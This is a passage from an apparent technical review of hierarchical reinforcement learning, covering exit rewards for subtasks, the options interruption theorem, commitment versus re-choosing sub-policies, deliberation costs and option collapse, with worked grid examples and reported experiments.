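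With an exit reward of zero, the left exit in the charger example is worth −3 to the sub-policy and the right exit −5, so it goes left. If the exit reward is the parent's value, the totals become $-3 - 10 = -13$ and $-5 - 4 = -9$, and the sub-policy goes right. The exit rewards don't have to match the parent's values exactly, because from this starting point the sub-policy makes the better trip whenever the right exit's reward is more than 2 higher than the left's.

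Designers can set exit rewards by hand, but doing it well means guessing the value of every end state under a good solution to the whole task. In practice, Dietterich usually gave end states that achieved the subgoal a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100. The subgoal must still be defined carefully. In the hallway maze, the subtask for leaving a hallway had to end at a different intersection from the one where the agent started. Otherwise the agent would have learned to take the easiest way out and step straight back.

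Pseudo-rewards could also distort the parent's estimates, since they aren't part of the real task. MAXQ avoids this by learning two completion values for each subtask. The subtask chooses its actions using the value that includes the pseudo-reward, and the parent uses the one without it.

An agent can also calculate the exit rewards. Dietterich describes a method that Dean and Lin proposed in 1995. It starts with guesses for the exit rewards, solves the subtasks, calculates what each exit is worth under the resulting policy, and then solves the subtasks again with those values as the exit rewards. In the charger example, guesses of zero send the agent through the left exit on a 13-step trip. The next calculation values the left exit at −10 and the right exit at −4, so the agent takes the right exit in the second round. Dean and Lin proved that repeating this converges to a hierarchically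 optimal policy. However, solving the subtasks many times isn't always faster than solving the flat problem once.

If the exit reward matches the main task's value exactly, the subtask approximates the main task, and solving it probably adds nothing new. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this point and propose a compromise. Their subtasks keep the main task's reward along the way, and the exit reward is the estimated value of the end state plus a bonus for a chosen feature of that state, such as being in a doorway:

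$$z(s) = \hat{v}(s) + (\bar{w} - w)\,x(s)$$

Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the estimated value on the main task, $x(s)$ measures how strongly the feature is present, $w$ is the feature's current weight in that estimate, and $\bar{w}$ is one of the highest weights the feature has had.

They illustrated this in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a doorway, with the goal in the second room. Part of the first room carried a penalty of 1 per step, so the best route went around it. An option trained only to reach the doorway quickly cut straight through the penalty area. Planning with that option took longer than planning with primitive actions alone, whereas planning with an option trained on the main reward plus a doorway bonus was much faster. All three eventually reached the optimal policy. A very large bonus would make the option cut through the penalty area again, because discounting favours collecting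 the bonus early and the penalty would be small by comparison.

### What the parent's value costs in reuse

When the exit reward comes from the parent task, the best sub-policy depends on that task. If the charger moves to the other side of the flat, the best exit may change, so the sub-policy for leaving the room must take the charger's position into account. Dietterich argues that, in general, a hierarchically optimal policy for a subtask may need the entire state, and that other tasks cannot simply reuse it. With an exit reward of zero, one sub-policy works for every position of the charger, though some trips will be longer than necessary.

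*Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that reusing subtasks can make a hierarchical description of a problem exponentially smaller than a flat one. The proof uses a chain of subtasks in which each calls the previous one twice and then earns a reward of 1. Ten such subtasks describe a task with a total reward of $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$.

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, showed that a subtask's policy can often account for how the subtask ends without depending on the whole state. They add a third term to MAXQ's two, for the rewards that come after the subtask ends. This term is hard to learn directly because it depends on nearly everything that happens later. Instead, the parent passes the subtask a value for each possible end state, and the subtask learns only how likely its choices are to lead to each one. They proved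 that this is enough for hierarchically optimal behaviour.

The subtask can also ignore any later reward that its choices don't affect. Suppose a taxi driver is choosing between two passengers, and a road toll depends on the traffic. If the traffic changes in the same way whichever passenger the driver takes, the toll changes the value of both choices by the same amount, so the subtask can ignore it. If the traffic changes with every minute that passes, a longer trip may lead to a higher toll. The subtask then needs the value of finishing at each time and place, which the parent can calculate from the traffic. This method fails when the traffic also affects a later decision inside the subtask, such as which road to take at a fork, and Marthi and colleagues found no compact exact solution for that case.

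On a 6-by-6 taxi grid with two passengers, the recursively optimal learner ended up slightly worse than the hierarchically optimal ones because it too often took generous passengers to remote places, which left the taxi badly placed for the next fare.

In the charger example, the parent only has to pass down one number, the 6 steps by which the right exit is closer to the charger, because only the difference between the exit values affects the choice. A sub-policy that takes this number as an input works for any position of the charger. The learning algorithm in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* generalizes this idea by giving each subtask a list of the values of its exits. The sub-policy then has to learn how to behave across a range of possible lists, which is likely to get harder as the number of exits grows. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes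 that MAXQ's designers can do something similar by adding the relevant facts about the state as inputs only to the subtasks where the exit matters.

For one class of problems, an agent can calculate the policy for new exit values without further learning. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses problems in which the agent acts by shifting the probabilities of the next state. If the agent has solved the same room once for each exit, a weighted sum of those solutions is the exact solution for any combination of exit values. Each weight is the exponential of that exit's value, so with values of −10 and −4, the solution for the right exit (−4) would get $e^6 \approx 403$ times the weight of the other.

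All this assumes that the agent can work out what the exits are worth. When both levels learn at once, even the optimal policy must be defined carefully. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) studies the best high-level policy on top of sub-policies that each solve their own subtask, which is close to recursive optimality. Suppose a subtask has one exit worth 1 and another worth 0.99. A sub-policy that takes the second exit is within 0.01 of the best, but it always ends at the wrong exit. The high-level policy's estimates may therefore get no more accurate as the sub-policy improves on its own subtask.

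Jonsson and colleagues rule this out with two conditions. A sub-policy that is nearly optimal for its subtask must end in each state with nearly the same probability as an optimal one, and it must collect nearly the same reward on the main task. In the example, the first condition allows the two policies' end-state probabilities to differ by at most 0.02 in total, but they differ by 2, the maximum. They proved that, under both conditions, the number of episodes their algorithm needs has an upper bound that doesn't grow with the number of high-level states, such as rooms in a building. In every case they know of that satisfies the conditions, each subtask's optimal policy is certain to end in one particular state. They leave open whether other kinds of subtask could qualify under different conditions.

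## Committing to a sub-policy and when to interrupt it

Under call-and-return, the high-level policy can't choose another option until the current one ends, even if the current one is no longer the best choice. Klissarov and colleagues call this limitation commitment.

Suppose somebody takes the cup while the robot is reaching into the cupboard, when the option still has 67 primitive steps to run. Another cup stands on a table, and setting off for it now is worth 0.45. If the robot finishes the reach first, and the trip to the table takes just as long from there, the delay reduces that value to $0.999^{67} \times 0.45 \approx 0.42$.

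### The interruption theorem

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proposed a rule for stopping early. Let $\mu$ be the high-level policy. $Q^\mu(s,o)$ is the value of continuing with option $o$ in state $s$ until it ends and following $\mu$ from then on. $V^\mu(s)$ is the value of letting $\mu$ choose again in $s$, which is the average of $Q^\mu(s,o)$ over the options $\mu$ might pick. The agent interrupts $o$ whenever

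$$Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$$

In the cupboard example, continuing is worth 0.42 and choosing again is worth 0.45, so the robot stops reaching. Each option keeps its policy, but its termination function becomes 1 in every state where switching is better.

The interrupted policy is provably worth at least as much as the original in every state, and strictly more in any state from which the agent has some chance of reaching an interruption. Suppose the agent may interrupt only its current option $o$ and must run all later options to the end. If it never reaches a state $s$ where $Q^\mu(s,o) < V^\mu(s)$, nothing changes. If it does reach one, it has collected the same reward up to that point, and its expected return from there is $V^\mu(s)$ instead of $Q^\mu(s,o)$. Its overall expected return therefore cannot fall. The same argument applies to each later option, so interrupting throughout cannot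 lower the expected return either.

The proof assumes that the options' policies stay fixed and that the values are correct. The agent can ignore some opportunities to interrupt, so it needs accurate values only where it uses the rule. For an option with a time limit, the value of continuing also depends on how long the option has been running.

If the agent used these values to choose its options, it already has them, so checking whether to interrupt adds one comparison per step. Sutton and colleagues call the result a nearly free improvement.

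Interruption can help even when nothing unexpected happens. In one example, an agent crosses a plane in tiny steps, using seven options that each head straight for a landmark. Running every option to its landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent cuts the corners and takes 474, while the best route using primitive movements takes 425. In another example, the agent must move a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at 1, and another, available from 0.5 onward, brings it to rest at 2. If the first option runs until it terminates, the mass has to brake almost completely at 1, and the trip takes over 200 steps. With interruption, it takes 121, because the second option takes over while the mass is still moving.

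In *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Singh and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated aircraft that had to observe several sites and return to base before its fuel ran out. Clouds could form or clear over each site at any time. Planning in small movements would have involved about 24.3 billion combinations of state and action, but options for flying to each site reduced the problem to 874,800 elements. Over 100 simulated missions, the interrupted policy earned significantly more than the same policy under call-and-return. The call-and-return policy beat a planner that recomputed the best tour after every change in the weather but assumed there would be no further changes. In preliminary experiments, interruption worked almost as well with crudely learned values.

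### A grid with four different returns

Interrupting sub-policies corrects a high-level policy that learned its values while committing to each one until it finished. Liu and Jing use a small grid to show that such a policy may also have learned the wrong route, which interruption cannot correct.

The grid's columns run from 0 to 5 and its rows from 0 to 8. An obstacle fills the middle, leaving a corridor one cell wide around the edge. The agent starts at (4,0), near the bottom right corner, and must reach the top left corner, (0,8). Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. The high-level policy chooses between two subgoals, each five steps away, one in each direction around the corridor. The low-level policy walks to the chosen subgoal by the shortest path.

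Two corners contain a random jump, which takes no extra time:

- An agent that arrives at the bottom left corner, (0,0), has a 50 percent chance of landing two cells further up, at (0,2).
- An agent that arrives at the bottom right corner, (5,0), has a 50 percent chance of landing at the top right corner, (5,8), which is five steps from the goal.

Suppose the agent always continues until it reaches its current subgoal. If it goes left, its first subgoal is (0,1). After four steps it arrives at (0,0). Without a jump, it walks one step up to (0,1). With a jump, it lands at (0,2) and walks one step back down to (0,1). Either way it has used 5 steps and needs 7 more, for a total of 12. If it goes right, its first subgoal is (5,4). One step takes it to (5,0), and without a jump it walks four steps up. With a jump, it lands at (5,8), close to the goal, but walks four steps back down to (5,4). Either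 way it has used 5 steps and needs 9 more, for a total of 14. Neither jump saves any steps because the agent must still reach its subgoal, so the best policy under call-and-return goes left and earns −12.

Now suppose the same policy chooses a subgoal again at every step. After a jump to (0,2), going back to (0,1) is worth −8 and continuing up the corridor is worth −6, so the agent continues up. It takes 10 steps with the jump and 12 without, for an average return of −11.

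The best policy for choosing at every step goes right. If the agent jumps from (5,0) to (5,8), it is five steps from the goal. If it doesn't jump, it steps up to (5,1) and back down to (5,0) to get another chance. The value of standing at (5,0) without having jumped is one step less than the value at (5,1):

$$V(5,0) = -1 + V(5,1), \qquad V(5,1) = -1 + 0.5\,V(5,0) + 0.5 \times (-5)$$

Solving these gives $V(5,1) = -8$ and $V(5,0) = -9$. The value at the start is then

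$$V(4,0) = -1 + 0.5 \times (-9) + 0.5 \times (-5) = -8$$

This is also the flat optimum for the grid. But under call-and-return, an agent following this policy walks back from (5,8) to (5,4) after a lucky jump, and its return is −14.

| High-level policy | Runs each subgoal to the end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Best for running subgoals to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Best for choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

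Liu and Jing divide the gap between −12 and −8 into two losses. Execution loss comes from not reconsidering while the agent acts, and here it is 1 step, from −12 to −11. Policy loss comes from training the high-level policy for the wrong schedule and accounts for the other 3 steps, from −11 to −8.

Interruption removes only the execution loss. At the start, the right-hand route has a value of −14 learned under commitment, so the agent never tries it. But an agent that went right, used the jump if it came and otherwise walked on would need only $1 + 0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 13 = 10$ steps on average.

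The bottom row of the table also shows that choosing a policy for one schedule and running it on another can be worse than using the less flexible schedule throughout. Liu and Jing proved that in any two-level hierarchy, the four returns come in the same order as in the grid, although some may be equal.

### When choosing at every step is safe

An agent can go further than interrupting when the rule applies by ignoring the options' endings and always running the option the high-level policy currently prefers. Liu and Jing proved that, with two levels, this is at least as good as any other schedule if the high-level policy is optimal for the schedule it was trained on. The high-level policy can always pick the running option again, so its best choice is worth at least as much as continuing.

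This reasoning assumes that the high-level policy can choose well in the middle of an option, where it may have no experience. In the grid, an agent that runs every subgoal to the end makes decisions at only five cells, and (0,2) isn't one of them. Q-learning over options would never estimate option values there, although intra-option learning could. Liu and Jing warn that choosing at every step may not help before the high-level policy has converged, and recommend learning when to interrupt instead.

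Selecting an option again at every step also requires that the running option can start from the robot's current state. The initiation set of the cupboard option contains only states with a closed cupboard, so once the door is half open the high-level policy can no longer select it. An option with a 200-step time-out can restart, but if the agent selects it again at every step, its clock resets each time and it never times out. The interruption rule avoids both problems because continuing is always one of the choices it compares. For goals that last a fixed number of steps, Liu and Jing suggest adding the elapsed time to the goal.

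With three or more levels, choosing again from the top can make things worse. Suppose the top level of a household robot can choose only whether to go to the kitchen or the bedroom. The level below it chooses the route and is rewarded only for arriving quickly. The robot is heading to the kitchen along the hall, where there is a cup it needs. If the top level chooses again, it still chooses the kitchen, but the middle level now switches to a slightly faster route through the dining room, and the robot misses the cup. Continuing along the hall would have been better for the whole errand, but the top level can't choose the route.

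Liu and Jing give a counterexample of this kind. Their theorem covers deeper hierarchies only if the top level can directly choose every subtask and action available to the levels below it. With that access, the top level in the example could make the robot stay in the hall. Hierarchies that hide details from the top level, such as Dayan and Hinton's, generally don't meet this condition.

### What the experiments found

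Liu and Jing measured execution loss in HAC, a system in which a high-level policy sets subgoals for a low-level one. They took trained policies and changed only how often the high-level policy chose a subgoal. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, had to walk to a goal. In a randomised version, the robot had a 10 percent chance every 10 steps of moving to a random place on the map. The table shows average success rates over 10 training runs, with standard deviations.

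| Task | Runs each subgoal to the end | Chooses at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, with random jumps | 49.1% ± 5.9 | 72.1% ± 2.9 |
| Ant, ordinary version | 91.7% ± 1.4 | 94.0% ± 1.1 |
| Ant in a four-room maze | 69.1% ± 5.7 | 71.3% ± 6.0 |
| Robot arm | 73.1% ± 4.4 | 76.3% ± 4.1 |

The gain of 23 points with random jumps is far larger than the variation between runs, while the gains for the maze and the robot arm are smaller than that variation. Liu and Jing added the jumps only during testing, so the large gain measures recovery from a disturbance that the robot had never met in training. In one recorded run, a jump at step 10 left the committed robot almost stationary until step 23, probably because its subgoal was now too far away for the low-level policy to act sensibly. Choosing again therefore helped partly by giving the low-level policy a subgoal it could handle.

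To measure policy loss, they trained option-critic agents in the four-room maze. The agents in the middle column below learned under call-and-return and chose an option at every step only in the test. Those in the last column also learned values suited to choosing options at every step. The numbers are average steps to the goal with eight options, with standard deviations over ten trained policies.

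| Maze | Trained and run with commitment | Trained with commitment, chooses at every step | Trained for choosing at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move in three goes to a random neighbouring cell | 28.9 ± 4.4 | 23.4 ± 3.2 | 16.8 ± 2.1 |
| One move in three goes to a random cell anywhere | 131.3 ± 27.7 | 104.8 ± 18.5 | 69.1 ± 11.6 |

Both changes lowered the average number of steps in all twelve combinations of maze, jump probability and number of options. Some results varied widely. With four options and moves to neighbouring cells, agents trained with commitment needed an average of 41.8 steps, with a standard deviation of 35.1, against 16.5 ± 1.8 for agents trained to choose at every step. A few poor policies therefore raised the first average considerably.

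In the mazes with jumps to any cell, training for the right schedule saved more steps as the jumps became more frequent. With four options, it saved 18.6 steps when one move in six was a jump and 48.5 when one in two was. In the mazes with moves to neighbouring cells, the savings showed no such steady pattern. On a simulated running robot without random jumps, switching to choosing an option at every step for the last quarter of training barely changed the average return with two options, which went from 2,257 to 2,269. With eight options, the average return rose from 2,111 to 2,268, but the standard deviations were above 600.

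### Why agents still commit while they learn

Choosing a sub-policy at every step may not be the best way to train, even if it is best in the end. In the four-room maze, Liu and Jing found that agents trained this way from the start learned much less effectively than agents trained under call-and-return.

One reason to commit to a sub-policy is exploration. Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor, 10 steps from either end, and has no information about which end is better. If it picks an end at random and keeps going, it arrives in 10 steps, but if it picks again at every step, it takes 100 steps on average to reach either end.

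Options also learn less when they are interrupted. An option gets its exit reward when it ends, so if another option takes over after one step, the interrupted option never gets that reward. The steps that follow come from a different policy, so they may misrepresent what the interrupted option does.

Liu and Jing therefore separate how the agent collects experience from what it learns. In their one-stage method, the agent collects experience under call-and-return but updates the high-level values as if it could choose again after every step:

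$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{o'} Q(s',o')$$

Intra-option learning, by contrast, weights the value of switching by the probability that the option would have ended in $s'$. Suppose a committed agent in the grid jumps to (5,8) and then walks back down to (5,4). The new update credits the jump with −5, the full value of (5,8) to an agent free to choose again, so the right-hand route gets its proper value even though the agent still wastes its jumps.

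The two-stage method first trains both levels under call-and-return, then freezes the options and trains the high-level policy to choose at every step. It ended up slower than the one-stage method in ten of the twelve maze settings. The frozen options had been trained only on the committed high-level policy's calls, and the retrained policy called them from different states and in different proportions. This is another case of the low level depending on the high-level policy's commands.

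### How often to reconsider

Klissarov and colleagues describe the choice between commitment and flexibility using $k$, the number of steps between checks on whether to switch. If $k$ equals the option's full length, the agent follows call-and-return. If $k = 1$, it can switch at any step. For values in between, the agent must keep track of how many steps remain until the next check.

The interruption theorem ignores the time and computation these checks take, so under its assumptions checking more often is never worse. A check takes little computation if the agent only looks up two stored values, but a lot if it requires planning or a language model. On a real robot, the world also changes during that computation.

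Suppose each check costs as much as one lost step, a 1,000-step errand contains one surprise, and each step of delay in responding to it costs one step. The agent waits $k/2$ steps on average before it responds, so the total cost is

$$\frac{1000}{k} + \frac{k}{2}$$

The number of steps lost is lowest, at about 45, when $k$ is also about 45. Checking at every step would lose about 1,000 steps, and checking every 100 steps would lose 60. If each errand had four surprises instead of one, the best interval would fall to about 22 steps.

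A designer who fixes the interval between high-level decisions in advance needs to know how often the environment will change. Zhou and Yu (2020), in *Temporal-adaptive Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the high-level policy misses critical moments if the interval is too long. If it is too short, the high-level policy decides as often as the low-level one, which defeats the purpose of the hierarchy. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a neural network that sets subgoals for its own internal reasoning, where a long interval can leave the lower level following a subgoal that no longer suits its state.

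An agent can also learn when to choose. In Zhou and Yu's system, the low-level policy outputs a gate signal $c$ between 0 and 1 along with each action. At the next step, the command to the low level moves by that fraction from the old command $h_{t-1}$ toward the high-level policy's new proposal $\hat{h}_t$:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + c_{t-1}\big(\hat{h}_t - h_{t-1}\big)$$

When the gate $c$ is near 0, the robot keeps its current command, and when $c$ is near 1, it takes the new one from the high-level policy. The test was a maze of small rooms where the agent had to collect keys in order, since each key opened the door to the next room. The gated system did well with one to four keys, while a method that switched every 10 steps did well only with one. The two methods differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. The gate doesn't reduce computation, because the high-level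 policy still proposes a command at every step.

*PACE* (2026) tests this more cleanly on puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent has a limited number of decisions per puzzle, and at each one it chooses a sequence of moves and how many of them to make before deciding again. With short fixed sequences it may run out of decisions, and with long ones it may push a box somewhere it can't be recovered from. With the same trained model and decision limit, the agent solved 3.1 to 15.6 percentage points more puzzles using learned timing than using the best fixed length, and it needed fewer decisions.

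The same idea applies to robot models that take in images and instructions and output an action chunk, a fixed-length sequence of motor commands. Designers usually set by hand how much of each chunk the robot executes before the model generates another. In *Continue or Replan?* (2026), a small additional policy estimates the probability of continuing and uses it to choose how much of the chunk to execute, while the robot model stays frozen. Other systems base this choice on the model's uncertainty, which they often estimate by generating several chunks at each step.

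The benefit of reconsidering also depends on how good the original choice was. Grislain and colleagues tested a simulated robot with and without the ability to replan when something went wrong. Before they applied their self-training method, replanning raised the success rate from 83.3 to 89.8 percent. After three rounds of self-training, replanning raised it from 92.1 to 95.2 percent, a gain about half as large, because the high-level policy's first plans were better.

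Designers can also penalize switching between options. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) introduces a deliberation cost, which is subtracted from the task reward whenever the agent switches to a new option. The agent therefore learns to switch only when the gain is larger than the cost. In the cupboard example, giving up on the missing cup gains about 0.03, so the robot stops reaching if the deliberation cost is 0.02 and finishes the reach if it is 0.05.

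This penalty applies only when the agent switches options, so an agent that compares its options at every step but never switches is not penalized, however much computing it does. The penalty is also useful in training, where it discourages learned options from ending at every step.

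## Options that shrink to one step or take over the task

Option-critic learns when its options end, but nothing in its training keeps them at a useful length. Options may shrink until each lasts a single primitive step, or one option may run without ending and cover the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes both failures, which together are called option collapse.

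Either failure turns the hierarchy back into a flat policy. Suppose all the household robot's options end after one step. The high-level policy $\mu$ then chooses at every step, and the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \mu(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s,o)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the current state, so this is a flat policy stored in several pieces, and the 30-second errand again needs 1,000 high-level decisions. If the option for driving down the corridor never ends, the high-level policy chooses only once, and the corridor option also has to learn to open the cupboard and grasp the cup. That is also a flat policy, and the other options get no more practice.

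A collapsed hierarchy can still earn a high reward, so researchers also track how long options last.

### Why learned options get shorter

A termination function affects the agent's return through $U(s',o)$, the value of arriving in state $s'$ with option $o$ still running. Rearranging the earlier formula for it gives

$$U(s',o) = Q(s',o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o)$$

where $A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$ is the option's advantage, the amount by which continuing is worth more than choosing again. A small increase in the termination probability $\beta_o(s')$ therefore changes $U$ by $-A(s',o)$ times that increase. Adding up the effects over every arrival gives the termination gradient of Bacon and colleagues:

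$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\vartheta} = -\sum_{s',o} d(s',o)\,\frac{\partial\beta_o(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,A(s',o)$$

Here $\vartheta$ stands for the parameters of the termination functions, and $d(s',o)$ weights each arrival by how often it happens, as in the gradient for the options' policies. A negative advantage makes the option more likely to end in that state, and a positive one makes it less likely.

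If the high-level policy always picks the best option, $V(s')$ is the highest option value in $s'$, so the advantage is never positive. When somebody takes the cup, continuing the reach is worth 0.42 and the trip to the table 0.45, so the advantage is −0.03 and the update makes the reaching option more likely to end there. When reaching is the best option, the advantage is 0 and the update does nothing. The update therefore never makes an option less likely to end in any state.

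Errors in the estimates therefore only make options more likely to end. Suppose two options are worth almost the same, and noise reverses their order on half of the visits. The running option becomes more likely to end on those visits, and nothing changes on the others. *When Waiting is not an Option* reports that in Atari experiments with option-critic, the termination probability quickly rose to 100 percent unless the designers intervened. Bacon and colleagues expected options to shrink, because primitive actions are enough to solve any MDP.

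The argument holds only if $V(s')$ is the value of the best option. If the high-level policy sometimes picks others, $V(s')$ is an average below that maximum. Suppose two options are worth 0.50 and 0.40, and the high-level policy picks the better one 70 percent of the time. Then $V = 0.47$, the better option has an advantage of +0.03, and the update makes it last longer. An option that is best in every state could then become less and less likely to end, until it takes over the task. Bacon and colleagues' theorem allows for a high-level policy that sometimes picks worse options. Their sample algorithm also picks options with some randomness, but its value updates assume that the agent will choose the best one.

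### A cost for ending an option

A deliberation cost of $\eta$ for ending an option adds a margin to the advantage in the termination gradient, which becomes $A(s',o) + \eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, an option worth 0.445 in a state where the best is worth 0.450 has a margin-adjusted advantage of $-0.005 + 0.01 = 0.005$, so the update now makes the option last longer. Bacon and colleagues had already added a margin of 0.01 in their Atari experiments. *When Waiting is not an Option* showed that a margin of this kind follows from penalizing the agent for every termination, even when it then picks the same option again.

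Longer options spread the penalty over more steps. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ at each step, its average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. A one-step option has $\kappa = 0$, so its penalty is the full $\eta$ at every step. With $\kappa = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the average penalty is about 2 percent of $\eta$.

The paper tested several costs on four Atari games. In a version that ignores future charges, a cost of 0.02 gave higher final scores than no cost on all four. The score rose from 1,950 to 5,400 on *Asterix* and from 2,625 to 20,100 on *Hero*, but only from 395 to 430 on *Breakout*. At 0.03, all four scores were lower than at 0.02. In *Amidar*, where the player moves around a grid of paths, options trained with a cost ended mostly at intersections.

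Designers must find the right cost by trial, because its effect depends on the scale of the values. A margin of 0.01 has a large effect when option values differ by 0.005 and almost none when they differ by 5. In 2017 experiments with simulated robots, Klissarov and colleagues found that performance did not rise in proportion to the cost. On the standard movement tasks, the agent used one of its two options only to gain momentum at the start of an episode, so the other option nearly took over.

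Johnson and Weitzenfeld varied the margin for a simulated robot in a four-room maze. With no margin, options lasted 1.03 steps on average, and training converged after about 92,000 steps. With a margin of 0.05, options lasted 8.7 steps, and training took about 240,000 steps. With a margin of 0.08, options lasted 45 steps, and training ran to its limit of about 500,000 steps. The shortest path found at this margin was 50 steps, compared with 31 with no margin. Preventing one-step options therefore slowed learning in this maze, and large margins also made the final behaviour worse.

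Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that depends on the state. Their target for the cost is the gap between the running option and the best alternative:

$$y(s,o) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\Big\}$$

If the running option is the best by 0.05, the target cost is 0.05 and the update makes ending less likely. If another option is better, the target cost is 0 and the negative advantage makes ending more likely. The agent cannot learn this cost by maximising its return, because any positive cost lowers the return, so the best cost would be zero. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train a separate predictor to match the target cost.

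They compared the methods in the four-room maze after 5,000 training episodes. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

| Cost for ending an option | Steps to the goal | Average option length | Switches per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Falls as the option runs longer | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Gap to the best alternative | 19.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

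The cost based on duration gave the longest options and the longest routes, with only about one change of option per trip. The gap-based cost gave the shortest routes, although its options lasted only three steps. In a second task, the agent steered a ball through a maze, and the goal moved after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, the gap-based agent reached the new goal 52 percent of the time, against 18 percent with a fixed cost, but the standard deviations across runs were 27 and 38 points.

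This method assumes that the agent can rank its options correctly. The agent calculates the cost from values that the cost itself affects, and Ammoura and colleagues leave open whether the cost and the values converge together.

### Endings chosen for predictability or diversity

Another remedy trains the termination function on an objective other than reward. *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains options to end in predictable places by maximizing $-H(X_f \mid o)$, where $X_f$ is the state in which option $o$ ends and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. An option that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0, while one that ends in any of eight places with equal probability has an entropy of $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. One-step options score badly if they start in many places, because they end next to wherever they began.

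The options' policies still learn from the task reward. In the experiments, training the endings to be predictable kept the options from all learning the same policy. The method needs a learned model of where each option ends. It suits options meant to reach a particular region, rather than options such as keeping a tray level while walking.

*Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) uses a similar objective, but to make options diverse. It estimates which option was running from the states where that option started and ended, instead of modelling where each option goes. Both methods rely on the endings they favour also being useful for the task. If the robot's options end reliably in the four corners of the kitchen, they are predictable and diverse, but none ends at the cupboard.

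### Choosing the length in advance

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) have the high-level policy choose both an option and how long it runs, instead of learning a termination function. The available lengths are the powers of two from 1 to 128 steps.

They argue that an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied, then prevents collapse. Suppose the best plan is to run one option for 64 steps. Running it once for 64 steps, twice for 32 or four times for 16 produces the same behaviour and nearly the same reward, so the bonus spreads the probability evenly over these choices. If all eight lengths were equally good, the average would be $255/8 \approx 32$ steps. This requires the high-level policy to have tried each length often enough to learn that they are equivalent.

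The trained agents chose long options more often than short ones. In one game, the option for gathering gold ran for 16 steps, exactly the best length. Henaff and colleagues removed or varied parts of the system but never removed the entropy bonus, so their experiments don't show whether the bonus kept the options long.

The method also needs a reward function for each option. An option may lose control before it has collected all of its reward, so the algorithm estimates the reward the option would have received by continuing. This makes each option's training target independent of what the other options do, but gives an option no credit for ending in a state that is good for the next option.

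The system processed 43,000 steps per second, compared with 50,000 for a comparable flat agent and 55 to 1,200 for four earlier hierarchical systems. This speed allowed training for 30 billion steps on *NetHack*, a dungeon game whose episodes often last tens of thousands of steps. The agent had one option rewarded for score and another for recovering health. It outscored three baselines: a flat agent trained on the score, a flat agent trained on a mix of both rewards, and a hierarchical agent trained on the score alone. The hierarchical baseline did no better than the flat agents.

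In a smaller game, the agent had to fight a crowd of zombies and retreat to heal. The baselines levelled off at about five kills, while the new system kept improving. In another game, the new system came close to the maximum score of 28, while the baselines scored between 20 and 23. In a simulated G-shaped maze, where the agent first had to move away from the goal, the new system succeeded about 70 percent of the time and the baselines never did, although flat agents solved the ordinary mazes. Useful option rewards probably contributed much of the gain, since the hierarchy without them gained nothing on *NetHack*.

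### What the learned termination function contributes

These remedies assume that it is worth learning when options end. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, question that assumption for termination functions trained on return. They investigate why option-critic does better in the four-room maze with more options. Longer-lasting behaviour is one possible reason, but adding options also gives the agent more policies to learn with and changes how much the high-level policy has to decide.

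The termination gradient pushes toward a rule that ends an option unless continuing is worth more than choosing again. If the high-level policy is greedy and uses the same values as this rule, an option can continue only when no other option is worth more, and the high-level policy would then pick it again anyway. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if every option ended after one step, so learning when to end options adds nothing.

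The high-level policy and the termination rule can favour different options if the high-level policy explores. Liu and Jing analyse an agent whose high-level policy adds a bonus to the value of options it has rarely tried, while the termination rule uses the values without the bonus. In their example, a good option pays 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, and a bad option always pays 0.5. With probability 1/16, the first two tries of the good option both pay 0, so its estimated value is 0 and the agent runs the bad option. The bonus soon makes the high-level policy favour the good option again, but the termination rule compares 0.5 with 0 and never ends the bad option. The agent then earns an average of 0.25 less per step than it would with the good option, forever.

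Over $T$ steps, the expected loss under the learned rule is at least $(T-2)/64$. If every option ends after one step, the loss is at most about $64 \ln T + 2$. For a million steps, the loss is therefore at least 15,600 under the learned rule and at most about 890 with one-step options. This does not contradict the interruption theorem, which covers a fixed high-level policy whose values are correct. Here, the rule prevents the agent from correcting a wrong estimate.

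Liu and Jing also give a case in which the learned rule does better. If the agent is already running the best option, the rule keeps it from wasting steps on worse ones. They conclude that a component that may help or hurt depending on the problem cannot be a reliable source of gains.

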